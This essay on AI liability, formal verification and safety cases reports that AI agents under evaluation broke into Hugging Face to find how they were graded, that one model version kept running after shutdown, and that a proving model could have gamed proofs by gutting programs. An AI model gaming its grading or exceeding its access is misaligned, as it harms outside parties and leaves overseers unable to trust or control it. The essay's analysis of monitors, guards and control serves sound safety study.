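Judges also have to estimate the probability of an accident after it has happened, when hindsight bias is likely to raise their estimate. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over their statements before a deadly earthquake. Bernstein thinks the court judged that they should have known more than anyone could have. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. For AI, a firm's best protection against this bias is a dated record of the risks it considered and the checks it made, and needing that record gives the firm a reason to make the checks.

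### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involved a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did both, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

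Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

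Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

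Rivers did not apply the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk, and Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. But the formula would have been easy to apply, because the airline already had the correct rule on its website and an employee could have asked the chatbot about it in a minute. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case matters mainly as a warning that companies can't easily disown what their chatbots tell customers. It also suggests that a notice telling people to check elsewhere, like the one New York City posted, may be a weak defence for a business.

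### Harm that liability does not reach

Compensation comes after the harm, and only if someone claims it. Many people would not go to a tribunal over $600. If 2% of the misled customers in the refund example made a claim, the company would pay out $1,200 a year. The monthly test would reduce that by $840 but cost $8,000, so a company that cared only about its own money would skip a test it had a legal duty to run. The test would pay for itself only if about one in five misled customers made a claim.

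Victims may also not know they have a claim. If an AI system wrongly rejects a tenant's application, the tenant might never learn that software was involved, and would find it hard to prove that it caused the rejection. Class actions help by combining many small claims, and public authorities can sue on people's behalf, as California has done against OpenAI. But lawyers and officials still need evidence of a pattern, which may take years to appear.

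Liability is weakest for the largest harms because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 million runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10,000 a year. It would save money by not spending $50,000 a year on a precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap if insurers charge careless firms more, although payouts cannot make up for deaths.

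Penalties also have a poor record of making people do an easy check. Courts have kept finding invented citations in legal filings since Castel imposed widely reported fines in 2023. Liability probably works better on companies that can turn a court's decision into a standard procedure than on individuals working to a deadline.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

A regulator can instead require precautions before anyone gets hurt. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems, mostly the companies that develop them, to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. While the EU was negotiating the law, the main dispute over this article was whether companies could consider cost.

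The European Commission's 2021 proposal required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this sounded strict but was unworkable, because a company can always add one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on a similar phrase with no allowance for cost. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, companies would stop at whatever the industry was already doing, and competition can lower that standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cited Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI.

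Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which risks would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and companies could weigh precautions against a system's benefits. A company judging its own product has an interest in finding the remaining risk reasonable, so they wanted regulators and affected people to have a say. They also suggested a compromise from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can skip a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a company can skip a precaution whose burden is only slightly greater than the harm it prevents.

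The final 2024 text combined elements of both sides' positions. Companies must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", the Parliament's phrase, and the word "reasonably" no longer appears before "judged". But another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that companies can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The text does not state plainly how far companies may take cost into account, so technical standards bodies, regulators and eventually courts will have to decide.

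Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. This makes it harder to move a limit after a disappointing result, as NASA did with its O-rings. Authorities will be able to fine a company for breaking the rules even if no victim comes forward. None of this applies yet, and after the postponement of July 2026 the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

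## What formal assurance proves, what it costs and how it fails

If a provider testing a system under Article 9 allows one serious error in a hundred, a few hundred cases are enough to show that the system passes. If the limit is one in a billion, no provider could run enough tests. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades and deal with it through formal assurance, which combines measurement with proofs and safety cases.

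### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks, and a failure on one task makes a failure on the next no more or less likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

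p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A small local trial of 100 cases with no failures therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost 3%.

Showing that a system fails at most once in a million demands takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. A computer may run three million trials quickly if another program can mark the answers. If a person has to mark them at one a minute, the marking takes 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

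Aviation regulators demand far more than that. A fault that would prevent a commercial aircraft from flying and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts this at roughly one such failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without such a failure to show this, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

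Two papers published in 1993 made this argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing could not measure failure rates this low. Running several versions of a program together doesn't solve this, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what a failure-free record predicts. If every failure rate is considered equally likely at the start, a system that has run for n hours without failing has an n/(n + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another n hours, and a 99% chance of lasting only about another n/100.

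Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A company would need to drive its cars three billion miles without a fatal accident to show, through road testing alone, that they have no more than one per billion miles. A thousand cars travelling at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

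The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble real use. Attackers violate the second assumption because they look for inputs that cause failures. A bank that tested its chatbot on three million questions from ordinary customers would learn very little about how the chatbot responds to someone trying to trick it.

Regulators do not rely on testing alone to approve aircraft software. The engineers also know how the program works and can explain why it should contain no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this makes the engineers 95% confident that there are none, n hours without a failure are enough to predict about 10n more. The engineers also don't have to vouch for the aircraft's whole lifetime at the start. Covering the first 100,000 hours, when few of the aircraft are flying, takes about 10,000 hours of testing, which ten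 test rigs could do in six weeks. The first year of service then provides evidence for the second. The makers of a neural network may not be able to claim that tenfold gain, because the network's behaviour comes from training and they can't explain in comparable detail why it should have no dangerous faults.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses deduction instead of counting. A typical theorem states that a program meets its specification for every possible input, as long as the machine behaves as a mathematical model describes. Unlike a test, which can reveal a failure on one input, a proof can rule out failure even on inputs that no tester would think of trying.

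The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the others can access. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the verification cost $4 million, or about $460 a line. The original proof, completed in 2009, showed that the C code did what a mathematical description of the kernel required. It assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, made no mistakes.

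Every proof depends on assumptions of this kind, and bugs can exist in the parts it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in the Lean language's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

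A proof may also leave out a property that users care about. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents proofs that encryption code produces the results its published standards require. The programmers also wrote the code to prevent attackers from working out a secret key from how long a computation takes, but the proofs don't cover this protection. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the verified properties instead.

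### The proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the motive was that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough.

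Most libraries have no formal specification, so Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzzing tests. In fuzzing, a short program called a harness feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. The companies turned each harness into a theorem that the harness finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed internal checks. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a small checking program accepted or rejected it.

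Nobody has to read these proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines each. Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because it does little harm if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Claude might still have cheated by changing the program. When it found a real bug, it could patch the library and prove the theorem for the patched version, and an easy way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing was unlikely to reach because only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger them. The project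 took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents also verified the complete kernel of xv6, a small operating system written for teaching.

| Project | What was verified | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, against a full description of its behaviour | 20 person-years |
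| xv6 | Kernel of 6,657 lines, against one precisely stated theorem | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 harnesses for 123 libraries, against the requirement not to crash | A few weeks, with AI agents |

The efforts aren't directly comparable, because some are given in person-years, which count everyone's work, and others in calendar days. The theorems also differ in strength. A library that never crashes may still return wrong answers, unless its harness checks them, for example by compressing a file and confirming that it can be restored. Despite these differences, the size limit that Parnas described in 1985 is gone, though his objection that a proof is only as good as its specification still applies.

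Lim and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, use a small invented library to show why. Programs can open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library should limit each request to the data that remains, but by mistake it uses the block's total size as the limit. If the block holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 and then another 40, the second request returns the remaining 24 bytes and 16 more from whatever comes next in memory, which could be part of a password. The harness reads only once, when the remaining data is still the whole block, so a proof that the harness never crashes would be correct even though the library can still fail when a program reads twice.

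Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any sequence of requests the library's rules allow. Proofs with these harnesses are harder because the prover has to handle sequences of any length and all the data the library keeps between requests, so Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

The October theorems also apply to a simplified computer. They cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, but Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes that remark and describes an attempt by Zellic, a security company, to verify x86 programs. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the standard software library that Anthropic and Theorem used, and 316 in the version Zellic had to deal with. Zellic's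 first full theorem assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model in Zellic's test machine.

These proofs show that certain libraries don't crash, and people can rely on them without trusting the model that wrote them. The proofs don't cover Claude's own behaviour. To prove something similar about Claude's answers to customers, someone would first have to specify what a good answer is.

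### "Guaranteed Safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to extend such guarantees to what AI systems do in the world. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system's actions will meet the specification within the world model, or that the probability of breaking it is below some limit.

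For an AI system that schedules the valves in a chemical plant, the world model would contain the equations for flow and pressure and the failure rates of the pumps. The specification would set a maximum pressure for each tank. The verifier would approve a schedule only with a proof that the chance of exceeding the maximum was below, say, one in a million a year. The plant's owners would not need to understand how the AI system produced the schedule. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI.

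*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* sets out the main objection. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Tank pressure is an easy case because engineers can define, measure and calculate it. Proving that a chatbot won't make a user's depression worse would require a definition of "worse", a model of the user's mind and an accurate measurement of its present state.

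In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety replied that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. This is a good answer where the designers control the surroundings. If a warehouse fences its robots off from people, engineers need to model only the robots and fences, which is much simpler than modelling people. A company that sells a chatbot to the public can't separate it from people in this way.

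Even in the chemical plant, someone has to show that the world model is accurate, and only observation can do that. If engineers have watched 3,000 pump starts without seeing anything the model leaves out, such events could still happen as often as about once in 1,000 starts, by the rule of three. A proof based on that model cannot, by itself, justify claiming a one-in-a-million failure rate for the real plant.

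### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers use a safety case to combine proofs, measurements and expert judgement. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses the more general term "assurance case". Its standard claim is that a system "operating within its defined scope" will do its job without unacceptable risk.

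In a hypothetical children's ward, an AI tool suggests doses of one drug. A short conventional program, the dose checker, compares each suggestion with the maximum for the child's weight.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this ward, the tool will lead to at most one overdose in a million prescriptions |
| Argument | The dose checker refuses every dose above the maximum, so an overdose cannot reach a child whatever the AI tool suggests |
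| Evidence | A proof that the dose checker refuses such doses; two pharmacists' review of the table of maximums; a test that no prescription can bypass the checker |

The argument fails if the child's weight is wrong in the hospital record, because the AI tool and the dose checker both use that record. If a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, the record will show 44 instead of 20. The tool will suggest more than twice the right dose, and the dose checker will accept it. If one record in 2,000 contains this mistake, the ward can expect about 500 overdoses per million prescriptions, even though the proof about the dose checker is correct.

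*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a recorded doubt of this kind a defeater. In their version of the method, the people who write a case must refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. The hospital could make the dose checker reject weights that are implausible for the child's age. If that caught 99% of the wrong weights, five overdoses per million would remain. The hospital would then have to weigh each child again or make a weaker claim.

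A written safety case lets a pharmacist or nurse who can't read the proof find the weak step. This is its main advantage over an assurance that experts have checked the system. The advantage depends on somebody trying to find fault, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for supporting evidence, as the main dangers.

There is little evidence on how well AI assurance works in practice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, report that most AI evaluation methods come without evidence that they are usable or effective. They have run an early trial of their own method on two systems, one that tags business documents and one that helps allocate housing, and interviewed six experts about it. An organisation could test its own reviewers by removing a known hazard from a safety case and seeing whether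 they notice.

### Verified checks around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, think AI assurance can go wrong in three ways. It may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public.

Bloomfield and Rushby draw their main evidence from aviation. Aviation engineers describe a system's surroundings and purpose, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. Then they design the system and verify that it meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that failures in this last step have caused no accidents in modern aircraft, although the industry verifies its software mostly by code review and testing and rarely uses proof. The accidents came from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Before the two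 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing had not properly addressed the risk that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

They therefore find "Guaranteed Safe AI" incomplete. By their count, it covers three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. It does not explicitly include the steps they consider hardest and most important, which are searching for hazards, checking the requirements and making the overall safety case.

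The developer of a general language model can't easily search for hazards, because customers may use the model to write poems or run a pump. American regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but assess software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers work through a set of representative uses. They also criticise official frameworks for concentrating on catastrophes, since small risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

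Bloomfield and Rushby consider the usual methods of AI assurance too weak for critical uses. In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave badly, and the developer then trains it further to correct what they find. Bloomfield and Rushby think such testing justifies very little confidence, and that relying on changes to the model itself "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

They would rather trust the model as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can fully understand and verify. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, monitors a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and doesn't need a detailed model of the reactor core. The approach suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with the dose checker. A database account that can't delete anything does a similar job, so a firm that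 applies least privilege already has a basic guard.

Simple guards don't work for some tasks. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other cars has to detect them, so it probably needs machine learning to interpret the camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using layers of guards here, with simpler guards monitoring the more complex ones. They accept that designers will also have to make the AI components more trustworthy.

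### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and reached a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over 20 years. The original design, from about 1969, included a duct that carried hot air between the engines. Engineers connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, which kept parts of the duct hot in flight, and in 1989 they made the refuelling equipment permanent. Each change may have seemed reasonable by itself, but together they brought fuel and heat close together.

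A safety case is supposed to identify combinations like this, and the Nimrod had one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004 with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how many. QinetiQ approved the work when it should not have. The finished case listed the danger of a fire in the compartment but rated the risk tolerable.

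Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the earliest flights took place before the cooling system and the refuelling equipment were fitted. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted people to the danger.

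In his review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, Charles Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He was writing with hindsight, but the open hazards and the burst duct were on record before the fire. An engineer could have found the danger without advanced mathematics by looking inside the compartment, seeing the hot duct and asking where the fuel would go if a tank overflowed.

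Haddon-Cave still wanted aircraft to have safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house instead of by outside contractors. Nimrod is a good argument for attentive people over long documents, but a weaker one for leaving safety to plain judgement, because the plain judgement that a familiar aircraft must be safe made the safety case so careless.

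### When assurance is worth its cost

If a failure could kill someone, it matters whether a system fails once in 10,000 cases or once in a million, and only large-scale measurement, a proof or a verified guard can establish which. Proofs are especially useful against attackers, who may search for a harmful input that ordinary use would almost never produce.

Assurance becomes paperwork when the people doing it have already decided on the conclusion. Managers can check for this by asking what the safety case has changed. If it has never led anyone to redesign a system, restrict its use or postpone its release, the systems may not have needed changes, but it is more likely that the assessors weren't looking for faults.

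Cheaper proofs make formal verification worthwhile for many more organisations. Suppose a fault in a firm's payment software has a one in 200 chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. Removing it is worth $50,000 a year, or $500,000 over ten years. Reasonable care doesn't require a proof that costs $4 million, as seL4's did on the assumed salaries, but the firm should have one if AI agents can produce it for $100,000. Lim and colleagues say that, among other things, the computing cost of writing proofs still needs to fall before verification becomes routine.

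This weakens the sufficiency claim that specialist assurance would seldom repay its cost. But the saving applies mainly to conventional software, including the access controls and guards that limit what an AI system can do. A firm could make a simple precaution more dependable by proving that its permission system refuses every deletion, but it still could not prove that the model gives good advice.

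Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Keles estimates that AI has perhaps multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold. Buyers could once assume that a verified program had a meaningful theorem behind it, because researchers had staked their reputations on it and others had reviewed it. Now they have to ask which property someone has proved, for which machine and under which assumptions. A person who knows how the software will be used can often judge the answers without reading the proof. In Lim and colleagues' example, that person would only need to notice that the harness reads the data just once, and ask whether any customer's program reads it twice.

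## Whether basic precautions are enough for the most capable agents

Someone who knows how a program will be used can often judge whether a proof covers the right properties. People know much less about what a very capable agent will do, so these agents are the hardest case for the claim that simple checks are enough.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was graded. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reported similar incidents at Anthropic, and by September more cases involving OpenAI's agents had become known.

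### Bad security or bad alignment

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two opposed reactions to such incidents. Most security practitioners blamed the companies for leaving out basic precautions and did not think the agents had reached a new level of hacking skill. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, the effort to get a model to do what its developers and users intend. These researchers expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable, partly because agents may learn to reason in ways that people can't observe.

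Both groups can be right about July, because either well-aligned agents or a secure test environment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face. They disagree about whether the known precautions will be enough for later models. If the security practitioners are right, companies that adopt those precautions should have few incidents even with much stronger agents, while the safety researchers' view implies that incidents should continue at these companies. The incidents so far can't settle this, because it isn't clear that any of the companies had the known precautions fully in place.

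Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that securing agents takes more than applying methods from 30 years ago. They call this work AI control, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep up with more capable agents if people invest in it. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. If known methods would have been enough in July, the changes inside companies were the most urgent of the three.

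Some arithmetic shows why a precaution that works for one agent may fail for many. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Suppose that a single agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in some barrier, and that one success is enough. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

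1 − (1 − 0.001)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so the true figure would be lower. But an engineer who had tested the barrier with a few agents would still think it much safer than it was. To bring the chance that any of 700 agents gets through below 1%, each agent's chance would have to be about 100 times lower, or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a breach. A proof that the barrier has no flaw of a certain kind could well be cheaper. So specialist assurance may easily repay its cost for a developer running large numbers of capable agents, contrary to the sufficiency claim. The case for it is much weaker for a shop with one agent that reads order records.

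Kapoor and Narayanan also criticise many safety researchers for treating any agent outside human control as a catastrophe in itself, on the assumption that endless dangers will follow. They would rather name particular risks and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks urgent, because agents can carry them out without human help, and they also want defences against biological and military risks. People can at least test a defence against a named risk. But engineers can miss or mishandle hazards, which is what caused the aviation accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

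### What OpenAI's managers decided

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar (2026) object to officials and journalists calling the agents in the incident "rogue". They argue that the word suggests something unforeseeable happened and helps the company defend itself. They would start with what managers knew and chose to do, and they used OpenAI's own disclosures to compile a 64-day timeline.

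| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent doing things the rules did not allow | Let the tests continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Advised that there was no need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed that agents had compromised an internal system | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one version still running on 29 July |

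The break-in began on 10 July, three days after OpenAI resumed the tests, and lasted until 13 July. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

Hindsight bias probably makes the early alerts look clearer than they were, and the timeline doesn't show how many other alerts came to nothing. But the alert of 5 July was real. OpenAI found damage to its own systems, repaired some of it and carried on, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle after finding damaged O-rings. The monitoring had worked, at least in part, but OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule, written before the tests began, about which findings would stop them. Writing such a rule costs almost nothing, though obeying it may be expensive. The case is good evidence for the prevention claim,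 and it comes from a company with far more expertise than most.

Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but it doesn't show that anybody knows how to prevent the next incident. A company is responsible for running an experiment it can't contain, even if no one else could have contained it either. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and still regard the security of agents as an unsolved problem.

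### A philosophical objection to "rogue" AI

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the word "rogue" for a different reason. They think the usual fear of rogue AI is incoherent because it requires a machine intelligent enough to handle any situation, yet so literal that it carries out an order even when the result is absurd.

A chess engine can be that literal because it only has to handle legal chess positions. People carrying out a plan in the real world keep running into surprises, and sometimes they conclude that the plan makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra believe that general intelligence requires this ability to question one's own plans, and that language models lack it. On their account, a model continues a story that is already under way and can't step outside it. If they are right, the Hugging Face break-in shows a limit to the agents' intelligence.

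This is a reasonable objection to the story in which an all-powerful machine ruins the world by taking an order too literally, but it doesn't address a machine that understands an order and does something else. An embezzler knows what his employer wants, can reflect on his plans, and steals anyway. Agents also don't need general intelligence to do harm, since the agents in July were already intelligent enough to break into a company. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI is risky. If they are right, developers can build highly skilled agents that don't notice when a plan has stopped making sense, which counts against the expectation that such agents will fail early.

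### Whether minor uses reveal serious faults

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system lacking common sense would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They called this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". They are right about many products, but their argument doesn't hold when a system behaves differently in tests than in use, when it does harm during development, or when nobody can undo its first serious failure.

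Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only then. An agent's record on small jobs can mislead in the same way. If it completes 3,000 of them without a serious fault, its fault rate on such jobs is probably below one in 1,000. But if it is 50 times more likely to go wrong on important jobs, its fault rate there could still be as high as one in 20. This can happen without any deception by the agent, because important jobs are often longer and involve more access.

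In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that defenders have advantages over a deceptive system because they can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences outside the model. These advantages are real, but an ordinary firm that rents an agent usually can't look inside it. Someone else has to do that, and the firm needs a reason to trust the result.

The July agents did their damage during OpenAI's own tests, not while working for customers. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that one of the models behind them had recently been released and another had not. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six further cases OpenAI disclosed in September happened while the company was training or evaluating unreleased models. Testing is a safe way to find such failures only if the agents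 can't affect anything outside the test.

Tests of dangerous abilities are especially hard to keep low-stakes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with its models. There can be a good reason for this, because testers have to let a model try hacking to learn whether it can. But such a test is already a serious use of the model and needs serious precautions from the start. A customer's careful trial, access limits and human reviewers offer no protection at this stage.

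Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were "too confident" companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI system trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. They thought that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That expectation was wrong for OpenAI's agents, which were also pursuing a goal related to a score and were effective enough to break into another company.

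The concession about precautions damages the common-sense argument most. OpenAI had skilled staff, money, monitoring tools and an obvious interest in avoiding a scandal. Its failure makes it harder to assume that companies will carry out the checks out of self-interest, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was unable to do them.

Even a company that reacts well to failure needs to survive the first one, and so do the people around it. Parnas made this point about missile defence. Hugging Face could close the gap in its security and carry on, although nobody can undo the access the agents had to some of its data. If agents shut down a hospital's systems, patients could die before anyone worked out the cause. Where harm this serious is possible, a company has to justify its confidence beforehand. A record of small successes can help justify it, but only with an argument for why the serious cases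 resemble the small ones.

### Continuity and early warnings

Narayanan answers such worries with what he and Kapoor call the continuity hypothesis. He explained it to Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, in an exchange published in April 2025 (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). He expects AI's dangers to grow gradually, so that people meet weak versions first and build up an "immune system" against stronger ones. He warned against safety measures that work perfectly until they fail all at once. He also thought people should assume that every model can escape, so that nobody's safety depends on escape being difficult.

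Cotra asked Narayanan why he was so sure there would be enough warning. He thought progress was continuous by default, and that researchers could make it more so by measuring the right things. He also thought that policymakers who gave up on continuity would be left with arguments like a call for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. This last reason is about what makes a good basis for policy, so even if it is correct, it isn't evidence that warnings will come.

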